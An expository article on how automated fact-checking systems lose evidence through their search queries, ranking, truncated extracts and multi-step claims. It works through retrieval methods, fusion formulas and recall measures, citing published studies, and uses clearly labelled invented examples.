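# Missed evidence in automated fact-checking: search queries, ranking, truncated text and multi-step claims

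## How a checker that searches for evidence works, and where it can lose that evidence

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a factual claim is true. Most current systems search Wikipedia, a news archive or the open web for documents relevant to the claim, and a language model then reads the results and gives a verdict. Much of the early work was intended for journalism. The same systems now also check the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose answers often mix true statements with false ones.

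A checker that searches for evidence can misread what it finds, or it can fail to give the model the evidence at all, which leaves even a very good model with little to work with. In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey of 199 papers, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) divide fact-checking into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, verifying the claims and explaining the verdict. Missed evidence is mostly a failure of retrieval, which they define as identifying and ranking information from trusted sources that can support or refute a claim.

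### Why checkers split long answers into single claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and scored the share that Wikipedia supports. The average biography contained about 35 separate facts, so one verdict on the whole text would tell a reader very little. Even single sentences were too large to judge as a unit, since 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a related reason for splitting: a checker that judges everything at once can easily overlook a single false statement surrounded by correct text.

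A claim extracted from a paragraph has to make sense on its own, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) makes this a formal condition on every extracted claim. For example, the checker has to replace "she" and "there" in "She moved there in 1962" with names before searching for evidence. Some statements can't be checked at all, so VeriScore, a checker described in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), extracts only the claims that evidence could verify.

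Checkers search for evidence because models tend to accept what they have written when they reread their own answers. In *FactSearch*, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) report that a model checking its own output classified about 80% of claims correctly on a set of 50 questions and answers, compared with 91% for their searching checker. They took the self-checking figure from an earlier paper, so the gap is only a rough guide. Min and colleagues give a more principled reason to search, which is that they ask whether a source that readers trust supports the statement, rather than whether it is true in some global sense. That question can be answered, but every verdict then depends on the collection that the checker searched.

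A checker's verdicts can also affect how a model is trained. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a training method that runs VeriScore on a model's answers and bases part of the model's reward on F/(T+1), where F is the number of claims VeriScore finds factual and T is the total number of claims. If the search misses the evidence for a true claim, F falls and T stays the same, so the training would penalise the model for a true statement.

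### One claim from query to verdict

Suppose a checker is given this claim about an imaginary lighthouse: "Tarn Head lighthouse has had no keeper since 1987." The ninth paragraph of a town history page on the local harbour trust's website reads, "The station went automatic in 1991, and the last keeper moved ashore that autumn." That sentence refutes the claim, so the checker has to get it to the model that decides whether the claim is true.

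A checker that searches for evidence begins with a query, the text it sends to a search engine or other retriever. The simplest query is the claim itself. FactSearch instead has a language model write two queries for each claim. Fang and Mackenzie hope this will make the evidence less one-sided.

The retriever returns a ranked list of passages or pages. Sparse retrievers, such as BM25, score a passage by the words it shares with the query. Dense retrievers convert the query and passage into lists of numbers and compare those, so "no keeper" may match "automatic". Hybrid retrieval merges the two rankings. All the search results go into the candidate pool. For Tarn Head, the pool might hold a tourist brochure, a list of lighthouses, several reviews of a hotel called The Keeper's Rest and, with luck, the harbour trust's page.

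The deciding model reads only some of the candidates. Many checkers use a reranker, a slower model that reads each candidate together with the claim and reorders the list, and then pass on only the top results. These passages form the evidence packet. In the system built for the experiments in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a search returns at most 40 candidates, and the packet holds at most eight passages, with limits of 2,400 characters per passage and 16,000 in total. FactSearch passes on snippets, the short extracts that search engines show beneath each result.

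In the last step, the judge, a language model, reads the claim and the packet and gives one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. FactSearch has only two labels, factual and not factual, so even a claim without evidence must get one of them. If the packet contains the sentence about 1991, a competent judge answers "refuted".

A single-pass checker goes through these steps once, usually with the claim as its query. In adaptive search, the model uses the results to decide whether to search again and what to search for.

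With an invented claim one can simply stipulate where the evidence lies. For real tests, human annotators have to mark the passages that settle each claim, and these passages are the reference evidence. Three collections of such claims recur in the research:

- Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, many of them deliberately altered, and label each one against Wikipedia.
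- Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, gathered 4,568 real-world claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and paired them with questions and answers based on web evidence.
- Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, assembled about 26,000 claims that require facts from two to four Wikipedia articles, where each article is one hop in a chain.

### Four places where evidence goes missing

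A retrieval miss occurs when evidence that would settle the claim is in the searched collection but does not reach the judge. The harbour trust's sentence could be lost at several points.

A checker can lose evidence through its choice of search query. A search for "lighthouses without keepers 1987" may return pages about other lighthouses but none about Tarn Head, so the checker never retrieves the decisive page. Using the claim itself as the query can also fail because, as Thorne and colleagues point out, a false claim often lacks the words that would lead to its refutation. Their example is the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but the claim doesn't contain the word "Hawaiian".

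**Ranking.** The search may find the right page but rank it 23rd, when the checker keeps only the top eight. For a claim about the lighthouse keeper at Tarn Head, hotel reviews that repeat "Tarn Head", "lighthouse" and "keeper" resemble the claim more closely than a paragraph of local history does. *Checking Fact with Better Retrieval* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of similarity-based retrievers, because the passage most similar to a claim may not be the one that helps to check it. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, has a category for such cases called "sorting failure", in which the right passage ranks so low that the system may cut it off.

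**The extract.** The search may rank the harbour trust's page first, but the judge will miss the evidence in the ninth paragraph if it receives only a snippet from the opening lines about visiting hours. *ElementCheck* (2026) notes that one checker, FaStFact, works with document-level chunks of text because snippets can be insufficient.

Some claims need more than one passage, and a checker may find only part of the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues use the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three facts: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word that the passage about Alder shares with the claim is "France", and a checker has no reason to search for Alder until it has read about Mira. Jiang and colleagues built the HoVer dataset around this difficulty. They think a good multi-step claim has at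 least one supporting document that a retriever cannot reliably find by matching the claim alone.

An evidence set is usually incomplete because a bad query missed one of the passages, the ranking placed it too low, or the extract cut it too short. This failure deserves separate treatment because the search looks successful. The judge receives relevant, accurate passages about Acme and Mira, and nothing in them shows that a third passage is missing. More searching can even cause the loss. The system built by Pavlíček and colleagues reselects the packet whenever new candidates arrive, so a new passage can push out one that the judge needed.

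### Failures that resemble a miss

Sometimes the evidence is not in the collection. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 100 AVeriTeC claims against archived web pages. Annotators had cited at least one web page for 99 of the claims, but the archive held every cited page for only 39 of them. No query can retrieve a page that the archive lacks, so the remedy is a larger collection. On the open web, it is harder to tell missing evidence from evidence that the search failed to find, because nobody can list everything that a search might have found. *Look It Up* (2025), a study of language models with web search, classifies each failed search by checking in order whether the query was adequate, whether the results held good evidence, and whether the model used it. Its category for the second kind of failure, "source quality", does not separate pages that ranked too low from pages that do not exist.

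In other cases the judge had the evidence but got the verdict wrong. One claim in the FEVER dataset is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Pavlíček and colleagues' checker retrieved the sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed that verdict, a validation rule then changed it to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only this final label would wrongly suspect that the search had missed the evidence.

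*Fin-RATE* counts it as a retrieval error when the right passage is in the packet but surrounded by misleading ones. Under the definition above, this is a misjudgement because the passage reached the judge, although better selection might have prevented it.

"Not enough information" can also be the correct answer, in which case a checker that abstains has not missed any evidence. FEVER's annotators used the label when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. Under this strict standard, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. Schlichtkrull and colleagues likewise reserve "not enough evidence" for claims where evidence could not be found. They distinguish this from sloppy annotation, where a dataset gives a firm verdict that its recorded evidence does not justify.

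The distinctions matter because each failure needs a different fix, and researchers disagree about which one causes the most wrong verdicts. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, call retrieval the primary bottleneck, while Pavlíček and colleagues want separate measurements before blaming the search.

### Measuring what the search recovered

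The most common measure is recall at K, the share of the reference evidence that appears among the first K results. With E for the set of reference passages and R for the first K results:

recall at K = |R ∩ E| / |E|

Complete recovery equals 1 if the checker found every passage in at least one sufficient set of reference evidence, and 0 otherwise. FEVER's scoring also requires a system to select all the sentences a claim needs, but if several sets of sentences would each be enough, the system has to select only one complete set.

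Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant result for each claim. A claim scores 1 divided by the rank of that result, so 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average score over all claims.

Suppose a search for the Acme claim returns the passage on Acme's founder at rank 1, the passage on Mira's birthplace at rank 4, and the passage on Alder at rank 12. Two of the three passages are in the top five, so recall at 5 is 2/3 and complete recovery at 5 is 0. The reciprocal rank is 1, the best possible score, even though a judge who reads only those five results cannot settle the claim. At K = 20, both recall and complete recovery rise to 1. Usmanova and colleagues prefer recall over mean reciprocal rank because many of the claims they test need several documents.

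Recall can also understate how well a checker did. For the FEVER claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert annotator marked 34 additional sentences as evidence, most of them lines from his filmography. If any one of them is enough to support the claim, a checker that finds just one has all the evidence it needs, but its recall is about 0.03.

Pavlíček and colleagues measure complete recovery in both the candidate pool and the packet, which helps show where evidence was lost. The likely cause is the query or the retriever if evidence is missing from the pool, and selection if it is in the pool but not in the packet. Their full-archive test on AVeriTeC is coarser because it counts a cited page as recovered when any passage from it is recovered, even if the decisive paragraph is not.

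All of these measures depend on annotators, who also miss evidence. Thorne and colleagues had experts search all of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit, and found that the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the evidence the experts did. A checker may therefore miss the reference passage but still read another that settles the claim. This is common on the open web, where the same fact can appear in many sources, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues score evidence by approximate similarity of wording. Min and colleagues found what amounts to a retrieval miss by an annotator, who had marked as unsupported the statement that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on its page about *Românul*, but not on Arbore's own page.

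## Writing the search query

A good search query finds a page that settles the claim. For the invented claim about the keeper at Tarn Head, "tarn head lighthouse automated" would be a good query. It isn't a sentence and leaves out the year, but it would probably find the harbour trust's page. "Has Tarn Head lighthouse really had no keeper since 1987?" is more faithful to the claim but might find only brochures and hotel reviews.

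It isn't possible to judge how well a query will work just by reading it. Prieto-Chavana, Weeds and Weir (2023), in *Automated Query Generation for Evidence Collection from Web Search Engines*, compared machine-written queries with human ones for the same claims. Queries closer to the human wording usually did better. But some near-copies missed the right Wikipedia article, and some very different queries found it, often because a single name was enough. Bing also frequently gave different results when the researchers ran the same query several times in a row.

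### An early experiment with newspaper claims

The experiment is old for this field, but it tests the query alone, without a judge that could affect the result. Prieto-Chavana and colleagues had shadowed sub-editors at a British newspaper, who often began a check with a web search and reworded the query if no relevant page came up. To automate that step, they took 100 articles that *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* published in May and June 2021. For every sentence that contained something verifiable, annotators searched Bing until the first page of results included a page that could verify it. The dataset has 390 claims, each paired with the annotator's final query and the highest-ranked suitable page, which became the target.

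The researchers then generated queries automatically and ran each one three times. The table shows how often the target appeared in the top ten results in at least two of the three runs. The version of T5 used here is a language model with 800 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

| How the query was written | Target page found |
|---|---|
| The whole claim, copied | 17.2% |
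| Noun phrases from the claim | 20.5% |
| T5, shown three examples | 31.5% |
| Names from the claim | 32.3% |
| T5, fine-tuned on human queries | 41.8% |
| Results of all five methods merged | 49.7% |
| Human annotator | 93.6% |

Copying the claim was the worst method, and listing the names in it did almost twice as well. The fine-tuned model did better still, presumably because it had learned which name to keep and which ordinary words to add. But the list of names found the target for 30 claims on which the fine-tuned model failed, which is why merging the results helped.

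The human score is a poor measure of human skill because the annotators picked each target from the results of their own query, after as many attempts as they liked. The researchers then ran every human query twelve times over three days and dropped any claim whose target appeared in fewer than half of the runs. After that filter, a score near 100% was almost guaranteed. It fell a few points short mostly because Bing's results changed. About two months later, the target no longer appeared in the results for almost 5% of the claims.

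The machine figures, however, are probably too low, because pages other than the target may contain equally good evidence. For example, one claim gives the operating height of Europe's Galileo satellites, and the annotator chose the Wikipedia article on Galileo as the target. A query that found the European Space Agency's page instead would count as a failure.

This problem is likely to be worst for copied claims, because searching for a sentence copied from a newspaper tends to return other newspapers that printed the same thing. The annotators found many such pages in their results and avoided them where they could, so these pages were seldom targets. Some of them would have confirmed the claim, although a second newspaper repeating a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence is true.

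### How queries go wrong

Prieto-Chavana and colleagues sorted a sample of the fine-tuned T5 model's failures by cause. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of 30, so the exact shares mean little. T5 is too small to show how often current models write bad queries, but later systems have had to guard against several of the same mistakes.

In 30% of the failures, the query lacked a key term. One claim was that Hostelling Scotland, the Scottish youth hostel association, was turning 90. The human searched for the organisation's name plus "history", while the model searched for the name alone. Searching for the name alone seems more likely to find a booking page than a founding date.

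Another 27% needed context from outside the sentence. For example, one sentence about an opening ceremony in Tokyo's National Stadium doesn't mention the Olympics, because the rest of the article makes the event clear. The human searched for "tokyo olympics opening ceremony", while the model searched for "National Stadium in Tokyo". The researchers suggest also giving the model the headline or the preceding sentences.

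Dates are a common piece of missing context. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a checker that adds a date and a short description of each named entity to every claim before it searches. One test claim, to be judged as of July 2023, was that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors. A query that included the year found official figures of 93, while one without it found a page that gave 94 as of April 2024, which could easily have led a checker to confirm a false claim. Without the added dates, the system's average accuracy over five datasets fell from 76.0% to 74.1%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Some of that loss may have arisen after the search, since the checker also uses the date when it judges the claim.

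Sometimes the missing context is the reasoning behind the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues mention a claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks, based on the argument that making the vaccines requires a chemical extracted from sharks. Someone who searches for vaccines and sharks without knowing this argument may find nothing that refutes the claim. Knowing the argument lets them look up whether the vaccines require the chemical.

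In 17% of the failures, the model chose the wrong name to search for. One claim said that Priti Patel, then the British home secretary, was considering withdrawing from part of the European Social Charter, which gives citizens of 26 countries a discount on visa fees. The human searched for the charter and the fee exemption. The model searched for "Priti Patel", which could return thousands of unrelated pages.

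The model invented its query in another 17%. For a claim about a tax bill facing "the ride-hailing giant", meaning Uber, it produced "mup scotland", apparently left over from its training examples. A more capable model is unlikely to stray that far, but it might still guess the wrong company, which is harder to notice because the query looks sensible.

In another 7% of the failures, the model copied the claim until it hit its length limit. One query listed Colorado and Oregon and stopped just before California, the state whose vaccine lottery the annotator had looked up. The last 3%, probably a single query, looked fine, and the researchers suspected that the website or Bing's results had changed.

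A query can also fail by assuming the claim is true. "Why did Tarn Head lighthouse lose its keeper in 1987?" includes the year that the checker is supposed to test, so it favours pages that contain "1987" over the page that gives 1991. The newspaper experiment has no category for this error because it scored only whether the target appeared. But its human queries often avoid the problem by leaving out the value in question, so they work equally well whether the claim is true or false. For the claim that Galileo operates at 23,000 km, the annotator searched for "galileo operating height". For a claim about the size of California's lottery prizes, the query was "california vaccine lottery amount".

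Language models don't always keep their search queries neutral. In a worked example from Zhuang, the claim is that more than 225,000 people have died of COVID-19. The checker begins with neutral queries about the death toll, but a later one is "COVID-19 death toll exceeding 225,000 by October 30, 2020". A page giving a lower number matches that wording less well than a page that agrees with the claim. Neither experiment measured how often such wording keeps a checker from finding a refutation.

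Numbers also cause trouble in ordinary web searches. *Failing Forward* (2026) examines the worst-performing quarter of queries in four standard sets of web searches and uses a language model to explain each failure. The leading causes in retrieval were a need for numerical data, a specific product term and an ambiguous subject. Two graduate students reviewed samples of the explanations and agreed with about 81% of the labels. The queries were not claims, so the result applies only loosely to fact-checking. But numerical claims make up 22% to 34% of each of AVeriTeC's three parts, so a weakness with numbers would affect many real checks.

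### When the claim and the evidence use different words

A query can name the right thing, include the right context and still fail because the evidence uses other words. Researchers call this vocabulary mismatch. It affects sparse retrievers most, because they score a passage only on the query words it contains. The harbour trust wrote that the station "went automatic", so that sentence adds little to the passage's score in a search for "no keeper".

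Usmanova and colleagues measured the mismatch with Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a claim has 10 different words, its evidence has 30, and they share 4, the similarity is 4/36, or about 0.11. The averages for four datasets were:

| Dataset | Claims | Evidence | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
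| ClimateFEVER | Real-world claims about climate | Wikipedia passages | 0.122 |
| AVeriTeC | Claims from fact-checking sites | Web pages | 0.093 |
| SciFact | Biomedical claims by experts | Research abstracts | 0.087 |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts about climate | Research abstracts | 0.047 |

One ClimateCheck post, paraphrased, reads "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". It shares no words with the abstract that supports it, and the search returned an unrelated document about sea-surface temperature. In a subtler SciFact example, a word-matching search misses the decisive sentence because the claim uses "inhibits" for a drug's effect on tumour growth and the abstract uses "suppresses".

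The gap between 0.047 and 0.122 somewhat exaggerates the effect of informal language, because Jaccard similarity tends to fall as the evidence gets longer. ClimateCheck's abstracts are about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while ClimateFEVER's passages are about 80. SciFact is a fairer comparison because its abstracts are only slightly longer than ClimateCheck's. Its overlap is still almost twice as high as ClimateCheck's, so the style of the posts probably matters.

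Low overlap doesn't always prevent a search from finding the evidence, though. TF-IDF, a simple word-matching method, found 81% of SciFact's reference evidence in its top 20 results but only 34% of ClimateFEVER's, even though SciFact has lower overlap and the collections are about the same size. One likely reason is that Jaccard similarity counts all words equally, while TF-IDF gives rare words more weight. A biomedical claim may share only a few words with its abstract, but a protein name among them can be enough to find it. ClimateFEVER's claims also tend to need several passages, which makes high recall harder.

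*Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (Russo, Menini and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test by changing only the style of claims and keeping the facts the same. It used claims from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact in a neutral version, a social media version and several emotional versions. The whole claim was the query, and the retriever had to rank Full Fact's own article about it first. Word-matching search did so for 90% of the neutral claims, 77% of the social media versions and 78% of the emotional ones. A retriever built on a large language model dropped only from 96% to 94%, so a better retriever can compensate for much of the mismatch.

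The other option is to clean up the claim before searching. Russo and colleagues had Llama 2, an older open model, extract the main fact from each post. It reduced one angry post about deaths in Gibraltar after Pfizer vaccinations to the number of deaths, the place, the period and the vaccine, dropping the outrage and the hashtags. The extraction raised the success rate of word-matching search on emotional posts from 78% to 84%, but barely helped with the plainer social media posts. The stronger retriever's success rate on those plainer posts fell from 94% to 91%.

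The researchers also tried a harder collection, which held the sources behind Full Fact's articles instead of the articles. The stronger retriever found relevant material in its top ten results for 65% of the social media posts without extraction and 69% with it. Extraction reduced a hybrid retriever's success rate from 65% to 60%. Extraction seems worth using with word-matching search on emotional posts, but it needs testing first with other retrievers.

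### Questions in a critic's tone

Removing noise from a claim doesn't add the words needed to find evidence against it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to find those words by having a language model write questions that a critic might ask. Their checker first searches with the claim's verbs, nouns and adjectives. It then shows the model the ten most similar claims from its training data, with the questions human annotators asked about each. Each example begins "Outrageously," then gives the speaker's name and the claim, followed by "Criticism includes questions like:" and the questions. The new claim comes last, and the model continues the text with questions that the checker uses as further queries.

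In one example, Muhammadu Buhari, then president of Nigeria, calls it senseless that Nigerians pay less for oil than Saudis do. The annotators asked for the price of petrol in each country in October 2020, without assuming that the claim is true, and the two answers together can refute its premise. Other examples are less useful. For a claim that police in Florida arrested a couple for selling golden tickets to heaven, the question is just whether the arrest happened. Searching for that would probably return the same stories as searching for the claim itself, but the useful page is the one explaining that the story was an April Fool's joke.

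The researchers call the hostile tone crucial for finding additional evidence, but they give no figures for the same prompt in a neutral tone. The variety of the questions may matter as much. BLOOM, a model with 7 billion parameters, generated the most effective questions, outperforming the newer and larger Vicuna. The researchers attribute this mainly to BLOOM's questions covering more topics, which brought back a wider range of pages.

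In a manual check of 20 claims, searches using the claim and the generated questions found useful evidence for 9. Searches using the human annotators' questions would have found it for 16. The sample is small, but it suggests that the search engine could have returned much of the missing evidence if the generated questions had been better. Part of the gap is due to hindsight, however, because the annotators could see the published fact-check when they wrote their questions.

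A claim also has no single right set of questions. When two annotators worked separately on a claim about drinking in South Africa, one asked where the country ranked in alcohol consumption and the other asked for the average amount per person. Either answer might settle the claim. A system trained to copy one annotator's questions could therefore lose marks for a good query.

### Paired queries and search operators

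A narrow query can miss the decisive page because of one badly chosen word, while a broad one can rank it below many other results. PASS-FC searches with both kinds for every claim. The model writes a narrow query for precision, meaning that most of the results should be relevant, and a broad one for recall, meaning that the results should include as many of the relevant pages as possible.

For the claim that Michael Phelps is the most decorated Olympian of all time, Zhuang's prompt gives two search queries, "Who is the most decorated Olympian of all time?" and "Michael Phelps". The question leaves out Phelps's name, so it would work just as well if someone else held the record. The name alone can find pages that list his medals without calling them a record.

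The model may also use search operators, which filter the results. Quotation marks require an exact phrase, a minus sign excludes a word, and "before:" and "after:" limit the date. For a claim about the rock band Tesla, one query excludes "motors", "car" and "battery" to keep out results about the car company. The prompt allows date and location filters only when an earlier search has returned results from the wrong time or place.

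Search operators can also exclude the page that the checker needs. Using a minus sign to exclude "car" could remove a history of the band that mentions the car company in passing. In the Tarn Head case, putting "no keeper since 1987" in quotation marks would exclude the harbour trust's page.

Structured queries had a modest measured benefit. When Zhuang replaced them with plain questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the model, average accuracy over the five datasets fell from 76.0% to 74.7%. The loss was 2.6 points on one dataset and 0.6 or less on three others. The smaller losses are hard to tell from noise, since repeating an experiment on one of the datasets two months later changed accuracy by up to half a point. Zhuang calls the operators essential for precise retrieval, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The test also measured the accuracy of verdicts, not the quality of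 the evidence found. A better query may find a page that the plain question missed without changing the verdict, for example because another page had already settled the claim.

Queries in other languages helped by about the same amount. An English query shares few words with a Spanish page, an extreme case of vocabulary mismatch. PASS-FC can have the model write queries in up to two additional languages. When Zhuang forced it to do so in every follow-up search, average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. In the COVID-19 example, the first English queries found a count of 219,660 deaths, and the checker rejected the claim. A Spanish query then found a CNN report of at least 226,711.

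### Searching with a hypothetical passage

Another way to close the vocabulary gap is to have a model write a short passage of the kind that might settle the claim, which the checker then uses as the search query. For the Tarn Head claim, the model might write: "The lighthouse was automated in 1987, and its last keeper left the station that year." The date is wrong, but the passage contains "automated", "last keeper" and "station", so it resembles the harbour trust's sentence much more closely than the claim does.

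Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested two popular versions of this method. Query2doc joins the passage to several copies of the claim and gives the result to BM25. With c for the claim and d for the generated passage, the query in their tests was:

c + c + c + c + c + d

The repetition keeps the longer passage from drowning out the claim. HyDE works with a dense retriever. If g(c) and g(d) are the retriever's lists of numbers for the claim and for one generated passage, HyDE searches with their average:

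v = (g(c) + g(d)) / 2

When GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages, Query2doc raised recall at 5 on FEVER from 31.0% to 36.4%, and HyDE raised it from 26.8% to 37.3%. All seven language models the researchers tried improved recall on both FEVER and SciFact.

The objection is that the supposedly hypothetical passages may contain answers the model remembers. Language models learn from text that includes Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's evidence, and a sentence is easy to find when the query already contains it. If so, the method would work well on old, well-documented claims but help much less with a claim about last week's news or an obscure lighthouse.

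To test this, Yoon and colleagues split each generated passage into sentences and removed those that nearly copied the claim. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the reference evidence entailed any of the remaining sentences, meaning that the sentence must be true if the evidence is. They called such claims "matched". The share of matched claims ranged from 28% to 84%, depending on the dataset, method and model. The table gives recall at 5 with passages by GPT-4o-mini:

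| Search | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, claim only, all claims | 31.0% | 51.2% |
| Query2doc, matched claims | 40.5% | 63.3% |
| Query2doc, unmatched claims | 23.8% | 45.9% |
| Dense retriever, claim only, all claims | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| HyDE, matched claims | 40.0% | 68.4% |
| HyDE, unmatched claims | 23.4% | 50.8% |

Recall on the unmatched claims was lower than the recall of claim-only search on all claims. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks may overstate how well these methods work, and that the methods may be of limited use for niche or new facts.

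The figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the rows cover different claims. A model is more likely to produce a matching sentence about a famous person than about an obscure one, and evidence about the famous person may be easier to find with any query. The unmatched claims could be ones for which evidence is harder to find. To show that the generated passage didn't help with them, the researchers would need to compare the results with the recall of a claim-only search on the same claims.

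The matching test is also weak when the claim is true. Evidence that supports a claim entails any accurate paraphrase of that claim, and the filter removes only near-verbatim copies. The test could therefore count a model as having remembered the evidence when the model had only reworded the claim.

A more direct test would use claims about events after the model's training ended, so that it could not have memorised the answer. Such a test is probably needed more now, because the seven models all date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones have had more text to learn from, including more of the pages behind these benchmarks.

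## Ranking, cutoffs and measured recall

A query can find the decisive page and still not help, because the judge reads only a small part of what a search returns, and the ranking determines which part. The organisers of the 2025 AVeriTeC shared task, a competition between fact-checking systems, gave each claim its own collection of web pages to search. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that these collections averaged 2.5 million tokens. The system built by Pavlíček and colleagues limits its evidence packet to 16,000 characters, roughly 4,000 tokens, so the packet would hold less than 0.2% of an average collection.

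### Matching words with BM25

BM25 adds up a score for every query word that a passage contains. Usmanova and colleagues use the standard formula:

BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. Here f is the number of times t appears in the passage d, and L is the length of the passage divided by the average passage length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is larger when fewer passages contain t, so "Tarn" counts for far more than "since". The constants k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75 control how much repetition and length matter.

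In a passage of average length, a word that appears once contributes its IDF. Two appearances contribute 1.43 times the IDF and ten contribute 2.17 times, and the contribution can never exceed 2.5 times. In a passage four times the average length, a single appearance contributes 0.43 times the IDF, because a long text is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

The harbour trust's sentence about Tarn Head does badly under this formula, because "keeper" is the only useful word it shares with the claim.

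Part of the trouble is that sentences rely on their surroundings. A page about Tarn Head may not repeat the lighthouse's name in its ninth paragraph. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, tested a remedy on 13,106 articles from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. They picked out sentences that link to a source and had language models rewrite them to make sense alone. "He took office in 2019", for example, would become a sentence that names Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the Ukrainian presidency. When they searched all these sentences for evidence on each claim, the rewritten versions had a mean reciprocal rank up to 30% higher than the originals.

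The gain would probably be smaller in practice. The rewriting model was given the claim as well as the article, so it could use words from the claim, which later served as the query. A checker that prepares its collection in advance wouldn't have the claims yet.

### Embeddings and rank fusion

The lists of numbers that dense retrievers compare are known as embeddings, and the model that produces them is called an encoder. The retriever ranks passages by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's:

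cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The value is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, as those for "no keeper" and "went automatic" might. The encoder that Pavlíček and colleagues use represents each text as 768 numbers, which can obscure an exact date or a rare surname that word matching would keep. They chose an encoder whose supervised training data excluded FEVER, because one trained on that benchmark might find its evidence unusually easily.

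The two methods miss different passages, so many checkers run both and merge the rankings. Adding the scores together is awkward, since a cosine can't exceed 1 and a BM25 score has no such fixed limit. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks. If r(d) is the rank of passage d in a list, counting from zero, then:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + r(d))

The sum includes only the lists that contain the passage. Suppose the dense retriever puts the harbour trust's sentence first, at rank 0, while word matching puts it at rank 30. Both methods put a tourist brochure at rank 5.

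| Passage | Dense rank | Word-matching rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour trust | 0 | 30 | 1/60 + 1/90 = 0.0278 |
| Tourist brochure | 5 | 5 | 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308 |

The brochure gets the highest combined score, even though one of the retrievers ranked the right sentence first. Because of the constant 60, rank 0 scores only slightly more than rank 5, so two fairly good ranks add up to more than one excellent rank and one poor one. Most versions count ranks from one, which changes the scores a little but not the order here.

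A passage that only one retriever finds does even worse. If both lists stop after 40 passages, a passage in both scores at least 2/99, or 0.0202. A passage that tops one list and is missing from the other scores 0.0167, so it ranks below every passage found in both.

Even so, combining methods usually helps. Russo and colleagues combined word matching, a dense retriever and a reranker in their test with Full Fact's articles. For claims written like social media posts, the combination ranked the right article first 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the dense retriever alone and slightly less for word matching. For neutral claims, the combination reached 97% and the dense retriever 91%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from merging the two retrieval methods' results and how much from the reranker.

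### What a reranker can and can't fix

A dense retriever embeds each passage before the claim is available. A reranker, usually a cross-encoder model, scores the claim and passage together, so it can detect that a keeper moving ashore is relevant to whether a lighthouse has a keeper. Pavlíček and colleagues use a reranker that also takes the page title as input, which could supply the name "Tarn Head" where the passage omits it.

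A reranker would take far too long to read millions of passages this way, so it works on a shortlist. The 2025 shared task allowed an average of one minute per claim, so the organisers' baseline system capped BM25 retrieval at 5,000 sentences and reranking at 500. In the system built by Pavlíček and colleagues, the shortlist is the pool of 40 candidates. A reranker could move the harbour trust's sentence from the bottom of that pool to the top, but only if retrieval had already included it.

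Earlier research had found that a weighted sum of adjusted scores can order results better than reciprocal-rank fusion, but that recall is usually about the same. Pavlíček and colleagues settled for reciprocal-rank fusion because a fact-checker mainly needs the passage to be in the shortlist, which the reranker will reorder anyway.

### Recall at 5, 10 and 20 results

Usmanova and colleagues compared retrievers on four datasets. Two of them, BM25 and TF-IDF, match words. TF-IDF here ranks documents by the cosine similarity of their weighted word counts. Two more come from systems that did well in the 2025 AVeriTeC shared task. AIC CTU, the winner, uses embeddings of the documents in the collection, and SANCTUARY combines dense retrieval with a reranker. A fifth method picked documents at random, as a lower bound.

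(The researchers call SANCTUARY the runner-up. It actually came third, according to a University of New Brunswick thesis about the system, *An efficient evidence-based Automated Fact Checking system*. Second place went to HerO 2, which Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*.)

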